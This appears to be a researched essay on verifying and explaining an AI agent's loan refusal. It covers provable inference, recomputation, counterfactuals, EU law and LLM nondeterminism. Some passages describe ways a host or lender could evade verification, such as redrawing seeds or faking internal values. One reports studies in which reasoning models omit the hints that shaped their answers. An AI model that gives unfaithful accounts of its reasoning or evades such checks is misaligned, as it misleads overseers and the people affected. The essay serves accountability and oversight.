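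An airport passenger pulled aside for an extra search may wonder whether they were picked by a random rule or on somebody's whim. The authority cannot publish the full rule, because smugglers would adapt to it. It also has to keep its random number secret until the passengers have passed, or a smuggler could calculate which day was safe to travel. Under the scheme, the authority would commit to its rule and a secret number each morning and combine the number with each passenger's booking code. If a passenger complained, the authority could prove that the committed rule had selected that code, but it could not produce such a proof for someone an officer had picked personally.

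### False accusations

The person affected may also lie. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) examined the detailed protocol from Kroll's doctoral thesis. Kroll had analysed informally whether the protocol would expose a dishonest authority, but had not considered dishonest subjects. Künnemann and colleagues report that later analysis found that any subject could falsely accuse an honest authority. In the loan case, an applicant who had declared an income of €3,000 could claim to have declared €3,300, which would bring the debt ratio down to 37%. The ombudsman would be unable to tell whether the applicant was lying or the lender had altered the figure.

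Künnemann and colleagues repaired the protocol in two ways. In one version, the applicant also signs a commitment to the application, which the lender stores in a public log next to its proof. In the other, the lender has to build its proof on the applicant's own commitment. They used software to check 27 conditions for each version, which took about an hour and a half for the first and half an hour for the second. Both versions correctly identify who cheated, and anyone with access to the log and the complaint can carry out the judging procedure.

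These results do not cover lotteries, because the model leaves out random choices. The judge also needs a reliable way to find out whether a result was correct when the log is unusable, which in practice probably means a body with access to the secret rule. Finally, the authority can stall by publishing an invalid proof, which stops the subject's procedure so that no claim reaches the judge.

### Proving what a language model computed

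In the case of the refused loan, a proof of this kind could replace the host's label as evidence of which model was used. The host would commit once to the model's weights and then prove for each reply that those weights had produced it. The obstacles are the amount of computation that proofs require and the way models round numbers. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, whose last digits can vary between runs. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct answer, so most proof systems work with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

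Until recently, proving that a model had followed the stated procedure took too long to be practical. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that *ZKTorch* (2025), a system that converts models into a provable form, needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. They estimate that an older system, zkLLM, would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.

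In November 2026, Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (*Sable*, 2026). The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost 6.4 cents. In the same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights hidden (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same text (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026).

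By default, as Solberg explains, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That could be enough if the agent's verdict is the single word "refuse", but an application with a credit report and a lending policy would probably not fit within the limit. FlashProve also does not check random sampling or detect when the host has cut a reply short. Sable covers every token of the reply, where the reply ends, and the random draws, which come from a seed that the server did not choose.

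This last feature stops the host from trying seeds until the model refuses, but it does not stop the lender from doing so. Sable derives the seed from a number the client supplies, and here the client is the lender. The lender could send the same file with new numbers until it got a refusal, and each run would have a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues' remedy for lotteries would also work here. The applicant would write a random number on the application form, and the lender would have to combine it with a number it had committed to earlier.

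Such proofs cost a few cents per model call, so cost no longer rules them out for loans. Because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result months later, the host could wait and prove only the disputed refusals, provided it kept the weights, the input and the seed. The proofs are large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, but an auditor can check one in 19 seconds on a single processor core.

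Secrecy is a bigger problem, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. The lender would also have to use the whole-number version for its actual decisions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A file near the 40% guideline could therefore get a different decision than it would from the original model, so the lender should test the version it uses.

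### Recomputing within a tolerance

If the model has to run in ordinary arithmetic, someone with a copy can recompute the reply and allow for small differences. Karvonen and colleagues' method relies on a common way of choosing tokens, in which the system adds a random bonus to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, the bonuses are identical and their totals differ only by rounding. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

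Where the two disagree, the verifier measures the gap. Suppose the host's model wrote "refuse", but the verifier gets totals of 2.51 for "approve" and 2.50 for "refuse". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would suggest a different model, different settings or an altered word. The verifier sets the threshold from honest runs on trusted machines and normally averages over many tokens, because one token rarely carries enough information. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a cheaper, heavily compressed version of a model from the original almost perfectly.

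It is less useful for the applicant, whose case may depend on one word. With a gap of 0.01, the verifier would have to accept either verdict. Methods that compare the model's internal values instead of its choice of words are even weaker here. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model and record perfect values.

Recomputation also requires the weights, the full input and the seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed model has at most some of these. FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this requirement by proving randomly chosen parts of an ordinary run, with an allowance for rounding, while keeping the weights secret. Under its default settings, a host could still get almost half of the computation or half of the tokens wrong in every reply. Lowering that share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073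 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter method. The host commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only those along one path through the network. A full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 388 seconds, but it covers the whole calculation.

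For a disputed refusal, the ombudsman would want to know whether a method can detect a cheaper model and whether it can detect a changed verdict:

| Method | What the verifier needs | A cheaper model | A changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | The commitment to the weights, the input, the reply, the seed and the proof | Detected | Detected, but the lender can repeat the run unless someone else helps set the seed |
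| FlashProve, default setting | The commitment to the weights, the text and the proof | Detected only where it changes the checked token | Detected if the verdict is the checked token and the model always takes the likeliest one |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the input, the reply and the seed | Detected, usually within a few hundred tokens | Detected only if the gap is too large for rounding |
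| FlashProve-Next, default setting | The commitment to the weights, the request, the reply and the proof | Detected if at least half of the computation is outside the tolerance | Not reliably detected |

Song explicitly excludes small changes to the reply and a host that redraws its random numbers until it gets a reply it likes. These gaps are minor for a customer who worries about paying for a better model than the one that answers, but in a loan decision they leave open the manipulation that would matter most to the applicant.

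### A wrong rule, correctly applied

Even if the lender commits to the model and the instructions, lets the applicant contribute to the seed and supplies an exact proof of each model call, the proof would establish only that this model turned this file into a refusal. It would be just as valid if the file still listed the €200 debt that the applicant had paid off.

Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not make a practice good policy. Their example is a tax authority that gives extra weight to people with a certain postcode, gender and month of birth. Such a rule formally applies to everyone but may single out one person. If the rule is secret, the public cannot discover such targeting from a zero-knowledge proof, so a court or another oversight body has to open the commitment and read the rule.

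Reading a rule helps little when it consists of billions of learned weights. The institution can instead prove that the system has a particular property, for example that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different. It runs the program a second time with only that entry changed and proves that both runs gave the same result. But people have to choose which property to prove, and no proof can establish that gender was the right thing to test or that 40% is a sensible limit for debt.

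## Explaining the decision to the person affected

An explanation can give the applicant the reason for the lender's refusal, which a proof that the lender ran the stated model on the stated file does not. The applicant can use the explanation to correct an error in the file, contest the refusal, or change something before applying again. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, groups such uses under "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. Her example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain the result, so they could not check it for mistakes or learn what to do differently in their next job.

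Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from this interest, at least against institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, reply that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One worry behind such criticism is a double standard, because people rarely demand as much explanation from human officials. Vredenburgh's argument partly avoids this objection because it applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy without computers, but Vredenburgh still has to show that the benefits of explanations outweigh their drawbacks.

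Which explanation is useful depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contestation, which aims to undo the last one. An applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal as correct and asks for advice, which the lender has little reason to withhold. Applicants contest a refusal when they suspect an error, and the lender may prefer that nobody finds it. Advice to reduce debts helps with recourse, but it could distract an applicant from correcting a file that lists a debt of €200 a month that no longer exists.

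### Choosing what to explain

The lender has to decide whether to describe its general practice or this case, whether to list the main factors or say what would have changed the result, and whether to cover only the agent's part or the whole decision. The options serve different purposes:

| Explanation | Example for the refused loan | What the applicant can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
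| General logic | "Our agent compares debts with income and weighs the result with the rest of the file" | Plan a future application | Any error in this file |
| Main factors | "Your debt ratio of 41% counted most, followed by a gap in your employment" | Check the entries that mattered | How much would have to change |
| Counterfactual | "With €30 less debt a month, a refusal would have been less likely" | Decide what to change | Other changes that would also have helped |
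| Role of the system | "The agent recommended refusal and an employee approved it" | Decide whom to question | Why the agent recommended refusal |

Vredenburgh favours explanations of the rules and of how a system treats the population as a whole, with experts available free of charge to help people understand them. These explanations work well for planning, but they would not reveal the paid-off debt, which the applicant can discover only from the figures in the file. All four options in the table also concern causes, and a cause of the refusal need not be a good reason for it.

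### A counterfactual for the refused loan

A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if certain inputs were different. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change to the person's file that would reverse the decision. Huang and Grote consider the method easy for laypeople to understand. They also think it requires few resources, because the software can run the system on altered copies of the file without examining the model's internal workings.

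If 40% were a fixed limit, the lender could work out the answer by hand. The ratio falls from 41% to 40% if the debts drop from €1,230 to €1,200, or if income rises from €3,000 to €3,075. The lender could truthfully write that either change would have led to approval.

But the agent treats 40% as a guideline, and chance affects what it decides. Suppose, as before, that it refuses this file in three runs out of ten, and that it refuses in one run out of ten when the debts are €30 lower. The sentence "with €30 less debt, we would have approved your loan" is then misleading, because the agent might still refuse the altered file. It would also approve the original file seven times in ten, so the applicant might get the loan just by applying again. An accurate counterfactual is that €30 less debt would have lowered the chance of refusal from about 30% to about 10%.

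Software that searches for counterfactuals can also give wrong results by chance. If it runs each altered file only once, it might change the spelling of the applicant's street, get an approval and report that the spelling made the difference. To avoid this, the lender has to run each version many times. Ten runs are too few, because three refusals in ten for one version and one in ten for another could easily be a coincidence.

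If the lender kept the original random draws, it can also check whether this run would have ended differently with €30 less debt. That may matter to an applicant contesting the refusal. It is less useful for planning the next application, which will use new draws.

Even an accurate counterfactual can be bad advice. Huang and Grote, drawing on work by Karimi and colleagues, note that many methods treat the inputs as independent. If the applicant takes a second job to earn the extra €75, their employment history also changes, which may affect the agent's decision.

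Many counterfactuals can be true at once, so the lender also has to choose which to give. Without the paid-off debt, the applicant would owe €1,030 a month, or about 34% of income. The applicant most needs this counterfactual, but a search for the smallest change would stop at €30 and miss it. A lender could also deliberately pick the counterfactual that suits it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

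### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

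Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information, and the company challenged the order, citing a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna declined to enforce it because it thought the company had already said enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

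CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company owed her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court had reason to want a check because the information the company had given CK indicated a very good credit standing, while the actual profile had rated her unfit for a €10 contract.

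On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which in effect means that the explanation must be faithful. The GDPR also entitles people to express a view on a decision and to contest it, and the court reasoned that they need to understand the decision before they can do either. CK therefore had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, however complex the calculation. The company also had to explain any difference between her actual profile and the result it had sent her.

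The court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation).

If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Because this has to be decided case by case, the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

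The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In CK's case, the operator had refused the contract, not the credit assessment company. But the CJEU had already held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The loan refusal was probably automated if the employee who approved the result only clicked a button, but this right may not apply if the employee reconsidered the case.

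### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right can apply even when a human takes part, because it covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

The article covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and EU or national law can create exceptions. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that the article matters only to people who cannot demand an explanation under the GDPR. Someone may have neither right if a human made the decision with help from a system that Annex III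 does not list.

The EU has postponed both the logging duties and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to anything. But Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and Mahale treats the right as already in force.

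Article 86 does not state the purpose of the explanations it requires. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, a lender could not satisfy the article by writing that "several financial factors" led to a refusal.

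A letter that tried to satisfy both laws might read:

> An AI agent assessed your application and recommended refusal. Our employee, whose name appears below, reviewed the file and agreed. The agent used your income of €3,000 a month, your employment history and the debts listed below, which require payments of €1,230 a month. Debt payments above 40% of income count against an application but do not rule it out. Yours are 41%. The agent can reach different results on the same file. In 100 test runs, it recommended refusing your application 30 times. With debt payments €30 a month lower, it recommended refusal 10 times. We will assess your application again if you tell us that any entry is wrong.

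For this applicant, the list of debts would be the most valuable part, because it includes one they had already paid off. The test results would be the hardest to get from a lender, because they show that the agent usually approves this file. The CJEU did not consider a system that gives different answers to the same input. Still, a letter that concealed the role of chance would hardly describe the procedure the lender actually applied.

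### When methods disagree

Attribution methods assign each input a share of the output, so that a lender can say which factors counted most. The shares depend on what the method compares the applicant with. Suppose a scoring formula adds one risk point for each percentage point of the debt ratio and three for each month without work, and the applicant has a ratio of 41% and a gap of four months. Compared with a typical customer, who has a ratio of 25% and no gap, the debt ratio accounts for 16 points and the gap for 12. Compared with someone at the guideline ratio of 40% and with no gap, the debt ratio accounts for 1 point and the gap for 12. The lender could truthfully name either as the main factor, depending on the comparison it chose.

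*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of feature attribution methods to unstated choices. Some methods also test a model on implausible inputs, and users often read the results as causes when the method does not measure causation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on tables of data, the usual form of credit records, and found that none was best under all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce plausible but inaccurate explanations, which are particularly harmful when people rely on them to contest a decision.

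The problem remains when analysts examine the inside of a model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested circuit discovery, which searches a neural network for the small set of connections responsible for a behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and a task in which it must identify who receives something in a sentence. An analyst has to make seven choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale took every option from published software and combined them in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a result. A fixed program then turned each result into the kind of statement a company might file under the AI Act.

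Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of results) was that the behaviour was mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it was in the late layers. Pairwise disagreement rates can sound worse than they are, because if six of ten analysts agree and the other four share a different view, 53% of the possible pairs disagree. Mahale therefore also proposes a simpler test, that a company should file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses supports it. The lowest threshold considered was 80%.

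Statements written for the person affected also failed this test. They differed in 39.5% of pairs when only two statements were possible, and in 67.4% when there were eight. When every analyst used the same performance measure, the main figure fell only to 59.4%. It fell to 27.1% when the statements left out circuit size and only circuits of equal size were compared. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference, so the disagreement came from the analysts' choices, not from chance. Circuits of the same size agreed more often than randomly chosen ones, so the method did find something. The results cover one small model and one task, and larger models could be more or less consistent.

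Similar disagreements arise over which step of an agent's run was decisive. In a simple artificial chain of four steps, Mahale compared a rule that picks the point where the outcome became settled with one that picks the step whose own output made the difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. For the refused loan, the first rule might pick the model's final recommendation and the second the credit report, so the lender would have to say which question it was answering. The second rule also missed a decisive step in about one run in ten, because that step's direct and indirect effects cancelled out exactly and it scored zero.

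### The model's own reasons

A language model that refuses a loan can also write an explanation, which will probably be more readable than any attribution. But the explanation is another output of the model, and nothing guarantees that the reasons in it produced the refusal. If the lender generates its letter in a separate call after the decision, the model is given the file and the result and generates a reason that fits them, much as an outsider would.

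Researchers test the reasons a model gives by changing its input and checking whether it mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. Among the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the same test can be used on any model.

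The lender could apply this test to the refused loan by removing the employment gap from the file and running the agent another 100 times. If the refusals drop from 30 to 5, but the agent's explanations for the original 30 mention only the debt ratio, those explanations left out a major factor. If the refusals stay near 30, the gap probably had little effect on average, and leaving it out of the explanations was reasonable. The lender can test only the factors it thinks of, so passing the test does not prove that an explanation is complete.

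### Whether an explanation can reveal a mistake

Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant prove that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The applicant might have repaid the loan, or the refusal might not follow from the lender's own standard, given what the file should have contained. If the lender accepts anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 93% of people with this applicant's characteristics repay, the refusal is wrong by that standard even if this applicant would later have defaulted.

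A counterfactual establishes neither. Suppose the applicant learns that the agent approves an otherwise identical file at 40% and objects that two such similar files deserve the same answer. If the applicant is right, one decision is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

LIME, a common attribution method, has a similar weakness. It alters the file slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. The formula might show that asking for a larger loan increased the chance of approval, which seems backwards. If the applicant's intuition is correct, the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar files, but perhaps not for this one. Freiesleben and colleagues proved comparable results for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost never changes. A conflict between a correct intuition and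 the explanation therefore shows only that the model makes an error on some similar file. Most models make such errors, so the conflict is a weak reason to overturn a particular refusal. It might still justify a review, for which Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that should lead a lender to reverse its decision:

- **A wrong entry.** The applicant proves that the €200 debt no longer exists, and the agent approves the corrected file.
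- **Evidence that the file left out.** The applicant has a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Equally good models disagree about the applicant. If 70 of 100 would refuse and 30 would approve, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct.

Applicants can find a wrong entry only if they can see their data and run the model on corrected values, and an ordinary explanation often lets them do neither.

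In discrimination cases, however, a counterfactual can itself be grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who would have got a job interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, can demand a review without showing that the model misjudged their abilities. This is compatible with the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues, who deal only with whether a decision was accurate by the decision-maker's own standards.

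An applicant often has to prove more than that a different input would have changed the decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm rejected him partly because of personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his disorder had lowered the score and that it did not matter for the job.

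Ruling out discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics requires 1,023 counterfactuals. If the system is non-deterministic and each counterfactual is run 100 times, a single applicant requires more than 100,000 runs.

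### Trust in an explanation

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine an unfavourable court ruling that a judge had reached with the help of AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation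 and trust.

These results are a good reason for courts to explain their rulings, but they do not show that the explanations were accurate. Participants only imagined the ruling, so there was no real decision for an explanation to misrepresent. A false but courteous explanation might have raised trust just as much. If a ruling is wrong, an explanation that discourages appeals makes the mistake less likely to be corrected. A better test would include both correct and mistaken decisions, since a good explanation should make people less likely to appeal against the correct ones and more likely to appeal against the mistaken ones.

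Another danger, according to Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, is that explanations given after the fact can make a system seem to act for reasons of its own, which draws blame away from the people who built it. They can also make the people affected seem to have more control than they do, so that others hold them responsible for the result. An applicant who reads that €30 less debt would have helped may blame their own spending for the refusal, even though the agent would usually not have refused them if it had been run again.

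## Running the decision again

An applicant who distrusts a lender's explanation can ask the lender to run the decision again. The result may differ by chance, and a rerun may be impossible even if the system involves no chance.

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers with a statistical formula. The software company SAS compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average and converted the difference into an index. Teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

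The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts that SAS treated its program as a trade secret and withheld it even from the school district, which did not check the scores. The school district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed to do so, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Even without the secrecy, a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to check one, because the scores depended on one another. The school district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

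The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. In 1982 an appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a retest. Houston's school district objected that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". But a hundredth of a point could change a rating, since −1.99 and −2.01 fell on different sides of a cut-off.

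On 4 May 2017 the court ruled that the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure could go to trial. It rejected their other claims, partly because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. It also did not order SAS to reveal anything, reasoning that if a secret algorithm cannot meet minimum due process, the agency has to give up the policy and the company can keep its secret. The case ended in a settlement in which the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union AFT. Education Week (2017) counted the lawsuit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed at about the same time.

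The court considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method and from the right data. It treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question. A rerun could have exposed a wrong test result or a programming error, but it would have repeated any flaw in the method.

### Why the likeliest word can change

Anyone with SAS's program and data could have recalculated a Houston score, but someone with a language model's weights and the complete input may still get a different answer. For each position in a text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Hosted models often give different text for the same input even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random.

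The variation starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with a machine that keeps only three. It would store 1,230 + 23.4 = 1,253.4 as 1,250. On such a machine, the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose it has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

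- From left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
- If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8 and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

Real processors keep more digits, but a model adds very long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can change the last digits of the total.

The order in which a server adds numbers, and therefore its answer, can change with how busy it is. When it handles many requests at once, each core of its graphics processor can add up the numbers for one request from beginning to end. When there are few requests, most cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. A server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but each customer controls only one of them. A common theory is that answers vary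 because parallel cores may finish in a different order each time, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results were identical.

Usually the last digits make no difference, because the most likely token is much more probable than the next. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such changes in four models on four types of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may therefore be enough to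 estimate how vulnerable a text is to such changes.

For the refused loan, an investigator could look up the probability the model assigned to the word "refuse". If it was 0.99, rounding would almost never have changed that word. But the agent writes several paragraphs before its verdict. Wherever two words in those paragraphs were almost equally likely, choosing the other one could have led to different reasoning and possibly a different verdict, despite the high probability at the end.

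Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the texts later diverged in many other places.

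### The price of identical output

The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it handles at once. Using such software, Thinking Machines Lab got the same text in all 1,000 runs. The lab also timed a smaller model generating 1,000 short texts. This took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

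The slowdown was greater on busy servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow a whole batch of requests by 56%, because the server had to process all of them with the slower software. In tests reported in *CoRun* (2026), deterministic software cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. *CoRun* proposes keeping the ordinary software and filling each batch to a fixed size, because most ordinary routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's size and shape stay the same.

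By November 2026, making a model's output repeatable slowed serving much less. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast routines already add in a fixed order, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as its load changes. Their system fixes only the choices that depend on the load. On models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, whereas the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also found that, with ordinary serving on SGLang, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

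A deterministic mode may also fail to make results fully reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define determinism strictly, requiring that the same model, configuration, prompt and random seed produce scores for choosing each token that are identical to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each in two configurations, by varying the mix of requests, the size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. They also compared the scores from generating a text word by word with those from reading the same text in one go. On one model, three of the four configurations passed every test. On another, all four failed in every category, and one of them matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the mix of requests changed.

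A mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, so these failures are less serious than they may seem. Still, a lender should test the mode on the model it uses. Qin and colleagues also built their own system and proved, under stated assumptions, that it meets their definition. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than ordinary serving.

None of this helps with a decision that has already been made on an ordinary server. If the server's load on 14 September 2026 influenced the refusal, a deterministic rerun in March 2027 would produce the same text every time, but perhaps not the original text. The host has to use deterministic serving from the start and keep the same settings for the replay.

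The input also has to be the same, and it can change without the lender noticing. Many hosts insert the current date into the hidden instructions a model receives before the customer's text. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024, on questions whose answers did not depend on the date. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on maths problems. In the model used to compare several causes, changing the date affected accuracy more than changing the batch size, processor or arithmetic precision did. The date acted as noise, since no date was consistently better.

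Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a commercial model, over one week in December 2025. Its scores were identical when they repeated a test on the same day but differed by up to 4 points between days. A lender could run its agent twice in an afternoon, get the same refusal and wrongly conclude that the decision could be repeated in six months. For a fair rerun, the host would have to set the date back to 14 September. The original date also matters because the age of an entry in a credit report may properly affect the decision.

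### Same text, same verdict or same reasons

Exact replay is the easiest result to recognise, because a computer can compare two texts character by character, but it is stricter than most disputes require. If the first run produces "a debt ratio of 41%" and the second produces "debt payments of 41%", the replay has failed, but the difference does not matter to the applicant. Comparing only the verdicts is too lenient, because the reasons must also match for a decision to count as replicated.

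| What matches | For the refused loan | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Today's verdicts with one another | The agent refuses in every rerun today | Whether it would have refused in September |
| Today's verdict with the original | The agent refuses again | Whether it had the same reasons |
| The verdict and the process | It refuses again, from the same figures and because of the debt ratio | Whether the figures and the policy were right |
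| Every word and tool result | Exact replay | Whether the figures and the policy were right |

A match in the third row is hard to test automatically because someone has to decide which differences in the process matter. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, used a rough rule that counted two runs as matching if each step contained the same numbers and mentioned the same possible actions. On 32 invented financial cases, a small model's five runs matched in a quarter of the cases when it worked alone, and in none when five or more copies of it worked in sequence.

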